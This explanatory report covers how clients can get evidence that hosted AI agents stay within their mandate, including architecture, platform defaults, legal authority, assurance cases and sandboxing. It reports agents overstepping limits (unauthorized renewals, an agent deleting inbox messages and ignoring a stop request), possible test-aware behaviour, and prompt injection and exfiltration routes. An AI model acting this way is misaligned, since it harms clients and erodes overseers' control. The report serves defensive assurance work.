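# Client assurance for hosted AI agents: what evidence a provider can give that an agent will stay within its mandate

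## How hosted agents work and who controls which part

A hosted AI agent is an AI system that works inside a business's accounts and software while an outside company runs it. The business is the client, and the outside company is the provider. These agents read records, answer customers, change code and pay bills. A client that gives an agent this much access usually wants evidence that it will do its job and nothing else. How good that evidence can be depends on how the agent works and who runs each part.

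For example, an agent might be allowed to pay approved invoices of up to $5,000 each to vendors on a list that the client has approved.

### One invoice, step by step

An agent is built around a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude. The model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a mailbox or access a bank account. It becomes an agent through a harness, which is ordinary software that runs in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply requests and feeds the result back for the next round. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a harness does not in itself isolate anything. Isolation depends on the environment around it.

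Suppose a vendor bills the client $3,200 for repairs and a manager approves the invoice in the accounting system. In this example a nightly schedule starts the agent, but a person in a chat window, a Slack message or another program could also start it. The harness opens a session, which is one run of the agent together with a log of everything that happens in it.

The harness then sends the model the client's instructions, the night's task and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the agent can request, such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. The first call might request all invoices approved since yesterday. The harness passes the call to the accounting system and adds the result to the model's next prompt. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared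 standard for offering tools to agents. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, which any harness that supports the protocol can call.

If the invoice is a scanned file, the model may write a few lines of code to extract the amount. That code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, processes and the network. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the harness starts a sandbox only when a tool call needs one, so a session that only looks up an invoice and pays it might never use one.

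To make the payment, the model outputs a tool call with the vendor, amount and invoice number. The payment system requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the caller's right to use the account. In Anthropic's design, the harness never holds the credentials for such tools. It sends the call to a proxy, a separate relay program, which fetches the credential from a vault and contacts the payment system. The payment system transfers the money and returns a confirmation, which the harness logs and shows to the model.

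In that last step, the payment system receives only a valid credential and a well-formed request. Unless someone has built a further check, neither shows whether a manager approved the invoice.

The text that the model reads is also a weak point. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the agent can wrongly follow text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, a line in the vendor's file might say "our bank details have changed, please pay the account below". The vault exists because of this risk. In Anthropic's earlier design, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by getting the model to read its own environment. The vault makes the credential much harder to steal, but it does not prevent misuse. A misled agent can still issue an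 ordinary payment call, and the proxy will attach the credential to it.

### The companies behind one agent

Five parties can be involved in the $3,200 payment. A model maker trains the model, and the provider runs the agent. A cloud host owns the machines, and a connector vendor runs the link, often an MCP server, to the accounting system. The client supplies the accounts, the data and the limits.

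One company often fills several of these roles, and sometimes two companies share a role. A business that uses Anthropic's agent service directly gets both the model and the harness from Anthropic. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) names Notion and Asana among the companies that build their own agents on that service. A business that uses one of Notion's agents deals with Notion, but Anthropic runs the harness, so Notion may have to pass questions about how the sandbox works to Anthropic.

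For agents that run on a provider's platform, OpenAI divides the responsibility roughly as follows. The platform's operator answers for the security of the service, for the infrastructure and for keeping one client's data apart from another's. The client answers for who may start the agent, what data it can reach, what authority it carries and when a person must approve. Credentials fall on both sides, since the platform must protect the ones it stores and the client must limit what they can do. If an intruder takes the payment key from the vault, the provider has failed. If that key can move $500,000 because nobody capped it, the client has. (Who pays for the loss is a matter for the contract.)

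This is a provider's view, and it leaves the client to answer the hardest question, which is what the agent should be allowed to do, though it is difficult to see who else could. The connector vendor is easier to overlook. OpenAI advises clients to ask third-party services for their threat models and past security audits before connecting them.

### Three ways to divide the work

Anthropic now offers its service in three arrangements, which KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) sorts by who runs each part. Other platforms divide the work in similar ways.

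| Part | Provider runs everything | Client runs the sandbox | Client runs everything but the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Provider | Provider | Client |
| Sandbox | Provider | Client | Client |
| Stored credentials for tools | Provider | Provider | Client |
| Session history | Provider | Provider | Client |
| Model | Model maker or its cloud partner | Model maker or its cloud partner | Model maker or its cloud partner |
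| What the client can inspect directly | Its own settings and its own business systems | Also the sandbox and its network traffic | Also the running harness, the credentials and the full history |

Where the provider runs everything, the client can check the instructions and settings it wrote. It can also download the session's history, although the provider's software wrote that history. The client's own bank statements, ledger and mail server are stronger evidence because the provider does not produce them. The bank statements, for example, show that $3,200 left the account and where it went, but not why. The client cannot inspect the harness, the sandbox or the vault, so it must rely on what the provider or an outside auditor says about them.

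The second arrangement moves the sandbox to the client. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which Anthropic places each session in a work queue and a program on the client's machines, called a worker, claims it. The model and the harness stay with Anthropic and send tool calls to the worker, which runs them locally and returns the results. The client can now examine the sandbox's software, configure the firewall and monitor the traffic. The contents of the tool calls and their results still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to continue.

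For the invoice agent, this arrangement may change less than a client expects. Running the sandbox determines where the agent's code runs, but calls to MCP servers take a separate path. They go from Anthropic's side to the server, through a tunnel if the server is inside the client's private network. If the payment tool is an MCP server, the payment call never passes through the client's sandbox, and a client that monitors only the sandbox will miss the action it cares about most. To make the call run on its own machines, the client can wrap the payment tool as a custom tool that its own worker serves.

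When the client runs the sandbox, the provider can see less of the system. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the company does not inspect the client's sandbox software and could not detect a compromised component inside it. It may notice unusual use of the key that connects the worker to the queue, but it cannot know that the key has leaked. A provider's assurance about the agent therefore covers less than it would if the provider ran the whole system.

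In the third arrangement, the client runs the harness as well. Anthropic opened this version as a private beta on 12 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that the client operates a server, its database and the workers, and can keep credentials in its own secrets manager. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a hosted agent, but it shows what a client still cannot control after taking over everything it can.

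*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) reports that every prompt and tool result still goes to the company that serves the model, including the contents of any file the agent reads. Vonk relied on the documentation and did not run the beta. When the client calls Anthropic's own interface and a safety filter declines a request, by default a different and possibly less capable Claude model may answer. The client learns of the switch only by reading the session back. This matters for assurance because the client may have tested its invoice agent on only one model. A setting turns the switching off.

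The client also becomes responsible for updates, logging and deleting old sessions, including any mistakes made in those tasks. In all three arrangements, the client can see what goes into and comes out of a commercial model such as Claude, but can't look inside it.

### The main platforms in late 2026

Anthropic launched its service, Claude Managed Agents, in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* still lists it as a beta, but any business with an Anthropic API account can use it. Clients can also reach it through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

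OpenAI has two hosted agent products. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first, workspace agents, as a research preview in April, and they are now generally available to business customers. Staff build these agents inside ChatGPT and share them with colleagues, and the agents keep running in the cloud when nobody is logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the second, which is for software developers, on 10 September. Developers use the API to build agents on the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI runs the harness for them.

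*Managed Agent Platforms* (Levi, 2026), a comparison from a security vendor, describes Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform as the most formal of three platforms in its approach to governance. The platform gives each agent its own identity, keeps a registry of agents and tools, and can route an agent's traffic through a gateway that allows or refuses each request. The registry and gateway were still in preview in July 2026, and a client should check whether that has changed before relying on either.

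Amazon's cloud business, AWS, separates the harness from the model more than the others do. *What is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore?* describes a managed harness that works with models from OpenAI and Google as well as those on Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS runs each session in a small virtual machine, and clients can also run agents on machines in their own AWS accounts.

Since that month, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a harness left on its default settings has received whichever model AWS currently recommends (Claude Opus 5 in most regions), along with standard instructions and built-in tools. AWS warns that these defaults can change and tells clients to fix the settings themselves if they need a fixed boundary. An invoice agent left on the defaults could therefore be running on a different model by spring without the client changing anything, and evidence gathered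 in the autumn would no longer describe the agent in use.

### Why clients ask for evidence

The most often cited figures come from *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey of 445 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. It found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organizations, and that only 8% of respondents said their agents never did so. Forty-seven percent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

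Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts handled the data. Zenity's involvement does not make the numbers wrong, but some descriptions of them overstate what respondents answered. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive said violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who did not answer "never". Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the page for the full report, also uses the word "routine", but describes the 53% as organizations whose agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes".

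The answers were also self-reported, which would be a problem whoever sponsored the survey. Only 16% of respondents had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some of the 8% who said nothing went wrong may have missed a violation. Other respondents may have counted a harmless misconfiguration as one. The survey cannot give a failure rate for hosted agents, because it covered agents of every kind and ran in September and November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI launched the products above. It is still decent evidence that security staff see agents overstep often enough to worry about it, which is reason enough for a client to ask about the risk.

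The phrase "intended permissions" also covers two different events. An agent may have bypassed a technical control, or it may have used its granted access for a purpose nobody wanted. A tighter setting might prevent the first, but the second can happen even when every setting is as the client left it.

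## What a mandate is, and what would show that an agent stays inside it

A mandate is what the client has engaged the agent to do, including purposes and limits that the technical controls might not capture. A permission is whatever those controls allow the agent to do, whether or not the client wanted it. An agent that misuses access it was granted breaks no technical rule, so the client needs the mandate to call that misuse a violation.

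### Mandate, permission, instruction and reach

Clients usually convey a mandate by writing an instruction, so the two are easily confused. But an instruction is only text that the model reads, and the model may misread or ignore it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The instruction described the mandate well, but no mechanism enforced it, and the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming. It carried on when the researcher told it to stop.

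Technical reach is everything the agent's tools, credentials and network connections could let it access, including through paths nobody wrote a rule for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an agent can invoke, as shown by its available tools, from what it is authorized to do.

For the invoice agent, the mandate is to pay what the client owes on invoices its managers have approved, within the $5,000 limit and only to vendors on the list. The instruction is the paragraph of the prompt that states this mandate to the model. The permission is whatever the payment system accepts from the agent's credential, perhaps any payment of up to $5,000 to a listed vendor. The reach also includes the mailbox, the accounting records and any website the sandbox can contact.

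### The renewal that nobody authorized

OpenAI's August 2026 security guide illustrates the difference between permission and mandate. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody engaged the agent to make contracts.

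In OpenAI's comparison, an employee recognizes a new commitment and asks someone. Conventional payment software stops, because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and go ahead. That inference is plausible, since the work does depend on the signing service. A lower payment cap would not help much unless it were so low that it also blocked ordinary invoices.

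The client might even be glad of the renewal, but *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the overstep still matters. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself. The user loses nothing important, but the decision was the user's to make.

Their benchmark left the forbidden action technically possible in every task, so it directly tested whether agents would exceed their mandate when their permissions allowed it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% where the overstep did direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, so a test that checks only for harm would miss many of these cases. Ordinary pressures, such as a lapsing subscription, led to overstepping more often than malicious instructions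 did (23.5% against 17.6%). The tasks were based on 44 documented cases of overstepping, so the 19.2% rate should not be expected in normal service.

### Two harder cases

A reviewer could point to the renewal as a single wrong act, but sometimes the problem lies in a combination of permitted acts. Suppose the invoice agent may also correct vendor records, for example when a vendor moves office. It receives a message with new bank details, updates the record and pays an approved $3,200 invoice. The client permitted both the update and the payment, but together they send its money to whoever wrote the message.

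OpenAI gives a similar example, in which an agent that has access to sensitive data and can send messages outside the company can leak the data. The client therefore has to review permissions in combination as well as one by one. This quickly becomes laborious, because ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before anyone considers the order of the steps.

The other hard case is a mandate that the client never stated clearly. Say the approved invoice is for $3,200 and the vendor's payment page adds a $40 late fee. Quite possibly nobody at the client has ever considered whether they engaged the agent to pay late fees. Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer science and law both recognize the problem of under-specified instructions.

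The law limits a human agent's authority with a rule about reasonable understanding. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, explains that this authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the objectives of the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. A driver who takes a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but someone asked to buy books may not sign away the principal's right to a trial over an unrelated matter.

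By that standard, a small late fee is probably inside the mandate. The renewal is more debatable than OpenAI acknowledges, because one could call the signing service necessary to the work, although it is a stretch to read an instruction to pay bills as permission to enter a new contract. A court can settle such questions afterwards, but the agent has to decide before it pays, and a provider can hardly promise that the agent's decision will match a judgement the client has not yet made.

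### Why an unauthorized act can still bind the client

A client often can't disown what an agent does outside its mandate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent acts with actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants the act. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that the agent may act for the principal. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, because dismissing an agent does not by itself change what outsiders believe.

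Companies have lost money this way without any AI. Bird & Bird's *A salutary reminder of the importance of following internal policies* describes how a supplier, Athena, claimed just under £980,000 from the British retailer Superdrug for buying less than the minimum quantity agreed by email. Superdrug argued that it had issued no purchase order and that its buyer had no authority to make the commitment. The court held that neither defence had a real prospect of success.

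It is less settled how far these rules apply to software. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who was sole reporter for the Restatement. DeMott argues that an AI agent is its user's tool and not a legal agent, since agency requires two persons. She adds that a business might still be liable under apparent authority when it holds the tool out in its dealings with others. Mik partly disagrees, arguing that if the agent is a tool, its user is liable even without that doctrine, and that a customer may not see the tool as a separate party anyway. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for instance, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website.

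Practising lawyers disagree too. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* takes the tool view, under which the terms an AI system accepts bind its user. Pinsent Masons, another law firm that advises on English law, expects such contracts to bind the user only if the system acted within its actual or apparent authority. US courts have not yet ruled definitively on acts outside an AI agent's intended limits, according to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*.

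UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024, is a template that countries may enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article protects a user who could not reasonably have expected the action, but only if the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

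Under all of these theories, the client would probably owe the fee for the subscription renewal, because the signing company received an ordinary renewal from an existing customer, with a valid payment, and had no reason to doubt it. The client could also end up owing the fee by keeping quiet. As Venable explains, a business that knows the facts and accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act may ratify it. The theories are more likely to give different results when the order looks odd. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and ask when a mistake becomes so obvious that the other party should have known.

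A principal can at least seek compensation from a human agent who exceeds their authority. An AI agent has no assets, so the client's recourse depends largely on its contract with the provider.

### Five claims that sound alike

The client may have to honour what the agent does, so it needs to know exactly what a provider is promising. A phrase such as "your agent stays within its limits" can mean five different things, and each needs different evidence.

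| Claim | For the invoice agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot do X | It cannot pay an unlisted vendor | The configuration of the control that blocks the payment, and the results of attempts to get past it |
| The agent has not done X | It has paid no unlisted vendor since March | A complete record of payments, preferably the bank's |
| The agent is unlikely to do X | It will rarely pay the same invoice twice | Repeated tests under realistic conditions, with a count of failures |
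| Someone will catch the agent doing X | The finance team will notice a wrong payment within a day | Planted errors, and the time until a person noticed each one |
| Someone will compensate the client if the agent does X | The provider will refund a wrong payment | Signed terms with their caps and exclusions, and the payer's ability to pay |

A containment claim is a provider's statement that the agent cannot or will not act outside stated limits. "Cannot" refers to the controls and "will not" to the model's behaviour, and evidence for one does little to support the other. A clean record is weaker than either kind of evidence, because an agent that has paid 400 invoices without renewing a subscription may never have encountered one that was about to lapse.

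The timing of detection matters. OpenAI distinguishes an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorized effect that was completed, and an alert the morning after a bank transfer concerns a completed effect. Compensation comes even later, and can help prevent a wrong payment only by giving the provider a reason to take care.

### The assurance case

A client rarely gets a single document that proves an agent cannot leave its mandate. It might get a network diagram, a policy file and an auditor's letter, and then have to work out whether together they support that claim. Safety engineers use an assurance case for this. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, quotes a standard definition of the term. In essence, an assurance case is an auditable document that uses concrete evidence to argue soundly for a claim about a system in a particular setting.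 When the claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call the document a safety case.

Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have since taken up the idea.

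An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent cannot pay an unlisted vendor". The evidence might be the payment system's vendor list and a log of 20 test payments that the system refused. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, for example that every payment goes through that system and the tests covered each way of naming a payee. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, regards the explicit argument as the method's main novelty, because ordinary standards specify only what evidence to produce. An explicit argument also lets a sceptic challenge specific steps, for example by asking whether the agent can add a vendor to the list.

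Such a doubt is called a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is inadequate, as the question about the vendor list does. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a bank statement with a payment to a stranger. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the strict rule that a case fails to establish its top claim if nobody can eliminate or mitigate a significant doubt.

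### The containment argument

A provider that claims its agent cannot act outside the mandate relies on an argument like the following, even if no one has written it down.

1. Every outside effect of the agent passes a known boundary.
2. Each boundary enforces its written policy.
3. The policy allows nothing outside the mandate.
4. The running system is the one that the assessor examined.

By premise 1, any payment, message or record change went through a boundary, such as a gateway in front of the payment system. By premise 2, the boundary let it through only because the policy allows it, and by premise 3, anything the policy allows is within the mandate. Premise 4 extends this result from the assessed system to the one now in service. The argument is valid and does not depend on anything about the model, so even a confused or hijacked agent would stay inside the mandate. This result is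 very attractive for a client, but it requires all four premises to hold without exception.

Premise 1 is hard to establish because people can list only the paths they have thought of. If the agent emails a vendor to promise payment by Friday, the email has an outside effect and may be binding, even though no money has moved. A web search that includes a customer's name also has an outside effect. Tests can find an unlisted path but cannot show that none exists. Sandboxing supports the premise by reducing the paths to a few that someone can inspect.

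Premise 2 can fail because of ordinary software bugs or, more subtly, because the boundary applies the right rule to a wrong description. If the gateway reads "approved: yes" from a field that the agent fills in, it relies on the agent's own claim. Yan built a proxy that used a language model to label tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then applied the user's rules. In a test on 100 unfamiliar tools, deliberately including hard cases, its action labels exactly matched the human ones 69% of the time. A confidently wrong label can trigger the wrong rule, however strict the rules are. Fixed checks on payee and amount largely avoid this problem, so permission scoping can best support premise 2 where the policy is simple.

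Premise 4 can fail even if nobody at the client changes a setting, as when AWS changes its defaults. A new model alone should not affect an argument that never relied on the old one, although a more capable model may find a path that earlier tests missed. New tools matter a great deal, and OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read today may be able to write after an update. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote machine is running, can help with part of this premise, but the client's own connected systems also change.

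### Why premise 3 is the hardest

The difficulty with premise 3 would remain even if the software worked perfectly. A mandate refers to purpose, while a policy refers to parameters such as vendor, amount and date. Suppose the signing company charges $900 for last month's usage, on an approved invoice, and another $900 to start a new contract. A gateway that receives only the vendor and the amount can't distinguish the two payments, so its rules must allow both or refuse both. If they allow both, the agent can start a contract outside its mandate, and if they refuse both, the approved invoice goes unpaid.

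The obvious remedy is for the gateway to require another parameter, an invoice number, and check in the accounting system whether a manager approved that invoice. This is a good control and would probably stop OpenAI's renewal. But it relies on the manager to judge the purpose, and the manager may approve a renewal notice that looks like a bill.

Some researchers try to capture purpose more directly. Credentials don't show whether the user's current request justifies a given tool call. To address this, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system that turns the request into an "intent certificate" and derives rules for that session. The rules can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them, which limits the damage from a bad certificate. However, something still has to interpret the request, and an invoice agent on a nightly schedule gets the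 same broad request every night. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) lists translating informal intent into verifiable rules as an open problem.

This puts premises 2 and 3 in tension. Simple rules are easy to enforce but capture little of the purpose. Rules that mention purpose come closer to the mandate, but they need an interpreter, which will sometimes make mistakes.

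Having a person interpret the mandate does not remove the problem. Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action. Most of their rules (114 of 140) required the system to ask them each time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under such rules, 133 did so because the person approved them.

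When the person with the authority understands a request and approves it, they seem to extend the mandate, so the action is no longer an overstep. This is less convincing when that person is clicking through the fortieth prompt of the day. Finance staff might do better than Yan's participants, who were laypeople in a simulation, but a client would have to test that.

The one sure way to make premise 3 true is for the client to declare that its mandate is whatever the policy allows. This is sensible for some clients. If nobody would mind a stray $900 renewal, the vendor list and the cap may cover everything the client cares about. The client must then accept the worst that the policy permits, which OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome that an agent can produce before another independent decision. A cap of $5,000 per invoice does not limit the total. Forty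 such payments in one night come to $200,000, so the client also needs a cap on the nightly total.

Otherwise, a provider can't establish premise 3 alone. It can show what the policy allows, but only the client can say what the mandate is.

### Judging a piece of evidence

The client can ask four questions about each document or test, whichever premise it is meant to support: is it specific to this deployment, is it current, can someone other than the provider check it, and could it have come out negative?

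Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, show several ways in which evidence from one setting can fail to apply in another. They tried to reuse Google DeepMind's own safety case for Gemini 2.5 for an imagined robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on the model. The case covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company's limit was $10 million. For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be a test report from the provider's demonstration account, with different tools and no vendor list.

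*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further and transfers no evidence between deployments. That is probably too strict for this purpose, because a test of a shared sandbox is relevant to every agent that runs in it. But the provider should have to show that the configurations match.

A client can't judge from the date alone whether evidence is still current. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends that the top claim name the system and model versions, the tools and the authority structure, and that the evidence state which changes call for revalidation. A client can ask its provider for the same information. If the provider can't say which changes would make its evidence out of date, the client can't know whether any of them have already happened.

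Commercial agents are hard to check from outside because companies publish little about their internal workings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of how agents obtain permission from users, could draw only limited conclusions about them for this reason. Still, an outside reviewer with access can find things that a provider's own assessment missed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught.

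Evidence that was bound to be favourable proves very little. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. To guard against this, *Assurance 2.0* suggests asking how far the same evidence would also support the opposite claim. A demonstration in which the invoice agent pays ten valid invoices fails this test, because it would look the same if the limits did not work.

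A better test uses invoices that should cause problems. In a test account that matches its live settings, the client can submit an invoice for $5,001, one from an unlisted vendor, one that no manager approved, and a renewal notice from a listed vendor, after writing down what should happen to each. The model might decline all of them before any payment request reaches the gateway, so someone should also send the same requests straight to the gateway. If the gateway lets the renewal through, premise 3 is false for this deployment, and the client must either add a rule or accept such renewals.

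## Sandboxing: limiting what the agent's code can reach

Sending forbidden requests to the gateway tests only one way for the agent to do harm. The invoice agent also runs code, for example to read the amount from a scanned invoice, and that code could send the client's records to a stranger without using the payment system. Text in a vendor's file might cause the model to run a harmful command, or the file might exploit a bug in the program that opens it. A sandbox limits what such code can reach, whatever caused it to run. This supports premise 1 of the containment argument, that every outside effect passes a known boundary.

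### From restricted processes to virtual machines

To open a file or contact a website, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how they control those calls and in how much their security depends on the kernel.

The lightest method runs the program as an ordinary process but has the kernel block access to any folder or network address outside a list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a tool for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The tool uses features built into Linux and macOS and needs no container, and its restrictions also apply to any programs the first one starts. This method depends on someone having listed the right folders and on the kernel having no flaw the program can exploit.

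A container gives the program its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network connections. But containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, so their isolation depends on that kernel being secure. Google Cloud Tech's *5 things every AI engineer should know about agent sandboxes* warns that when generated code runs on a shared kernel without isolation, one kernel exploit can compromise a company's whole infrastructure.

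System-call filtering reduces that exposure by refusing calls that the program should never need. The usual Linux tool is seccomp. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that on Linux the Codex coding agent combines seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool for restricting processes. NVIDIA's documentation for OpenShell, an agent runtime, describes using file restrictions to stop an agent from reading local passwords and keys, and seccomp with a low-privilege account to stop it from gaining administrator rights. Filtering relies on the allowed calls being harmless, and a useful program needs quite a few of them.

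The open-source system gVisor goes further by handling most system calls in its own software, so they never reach the machine's real kernel. Pluto Security, a vendor that examined Claude Managed Agents from the inside in spring 2026, found that Anthropic's sandboxes run on gVisor. Code inside them has full administrator rights, and seccomp is off. Pluto judged this a deliberate choice, since gVisor already intercepts the calls, though it would look alarming on a checklist. The isolation therefore depends on gVisor having no serious bug.

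A lightweight virtual machine, or micro-VM, has its own kernel. Hostile code that breaks this kernel must also break the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine, to get out. AWS runs each agent session in a micro-VM, and Docker uses micro-VMs as the main barrier in its agent sandboxes. Micro-VMs are generally the strongest of these methods, although they still rely on the hypervisor and the processor to keep the machines apart.

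### Files and outgoing traffic

Whichever method the provider uses, someone must decide which files and network hosts the code may reach. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both. Without network limits, hostile code in the invoice agent's sandbox could send out every invoice it can read. Without file limits, the code could alter system files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

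The simplest file limit is to give the sandbox only the files it needs for tonight's work, such as tonight's invoices rather than the whole archive. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes access tokens that open only the storage folders named in the agent's configuration. Clients should also ask how long files stay in the sandbox. Each Anthropic session gets a fresh sandbox and shares no files with other sessions. Google's sandbox lasts for seven days after the last interaction, and several agents can share one, so a harmful file from Monday's invoices could still be there on Tuesday.

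Providers usually limit network traffic with an egress allowlist, a list of the hosts that the sandbox may contact. A proxy outside the sandbox typically enforces the list, so even code with full control of the sandbox can't rewrite it. Pluto tried several ways around Anthropic's network limits, and all of them failed. It noted that the sandbox may be able to reach some of Anthropic's own infrastructure as well as the hosts on the client's list.

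An agent can still send data out through the hosts on its allowlist. Docker points out that its filter does not read the traffic, so an agent with access to github.com could use that site to send data out. A client can easily allow such a site by accident. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a single switch that lets the sandbox install software packages but also opens GitHub, GitLab and dozens of other hosts, and Anthropic can change the list. A client might turn the switch on just to install a PDF reader for the invoice agent. The agent would not need one, because every sandbox already has the PDF and text-recognition tools listed in Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*.

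Some platforms can also restrict the type of request. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how a client can let Codex fetch data but block requests that post or delete it. This helps, but a fetch can still send data out in the web address, and Anthropic warns that on some sites even a fetch changes something. Allowlists are also vulnerable because they use names while traffic goes to numeric addresses. OpenAI says that Codex's checks against manipulated name lookups reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, and it recommends adding a lower-level control for anyone who expects such attacks.

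### What the platforms allow by default

Many developers leave the network setting blank, so the default matters. OpenAI allows outbound traffic by default in the sandboxes of its Agents API, whereas Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox with no network access. The table lists the documented defaults for these and related products.

| Product | Default outbound access from the sandbox | What the client can change |
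|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, environment created through the API | Unrestricted, except for a general safety blocklist | Limit it to listed hosts |
| Claude Managed Agents, sandbox created in Claude Studio | Limited | Add hosts |
| OpenAI Agents API | Allowed | Turn it off, or limit it to between 1 and 100 exact host names |
| OpenAI Codex cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | Open it fully or to listed hosts |
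| Google Managed Agents API | None | Open it to listed hosts |
| Google Code Execution | None | No option documented |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Not publicly stated | Not publicly stated |

The entry for workspace agents comes from Levi's July 2026 comparison, which found no documented egress policy for them. Codex, which powers these agents, is offline by default, but Levi found nothing in the workspace documentation that extends this default to them. A client that wants to rely on the default should get written confirmation from OpenAI that it applies to workspace agents.

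A provider's example code can also differ from its defaults. In June 2026, the first example in Anthropic's setup guide created a sandbox with unrestricted access. The current example creates one with limited access, but a developer who omits the access setting still gets unrestricted access.

Even a strict sandbox setting may not cover everything the agent can reach. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools run on Anthropic's own servers, so their traffic does not pass through the client's sandbox. In July, Levi warned that the sandbox's host list did not restrict these tools, so an agent in a locked-down sandbox could still contact outside websites. Anthropic has since applied the host list to both tools under limited networking, so a security review from July would be out of date on that point. The list still does not apply to the tools under unrestricted networking or when the client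 runs the sandbox, and in those cases the client has to restrict them separately.

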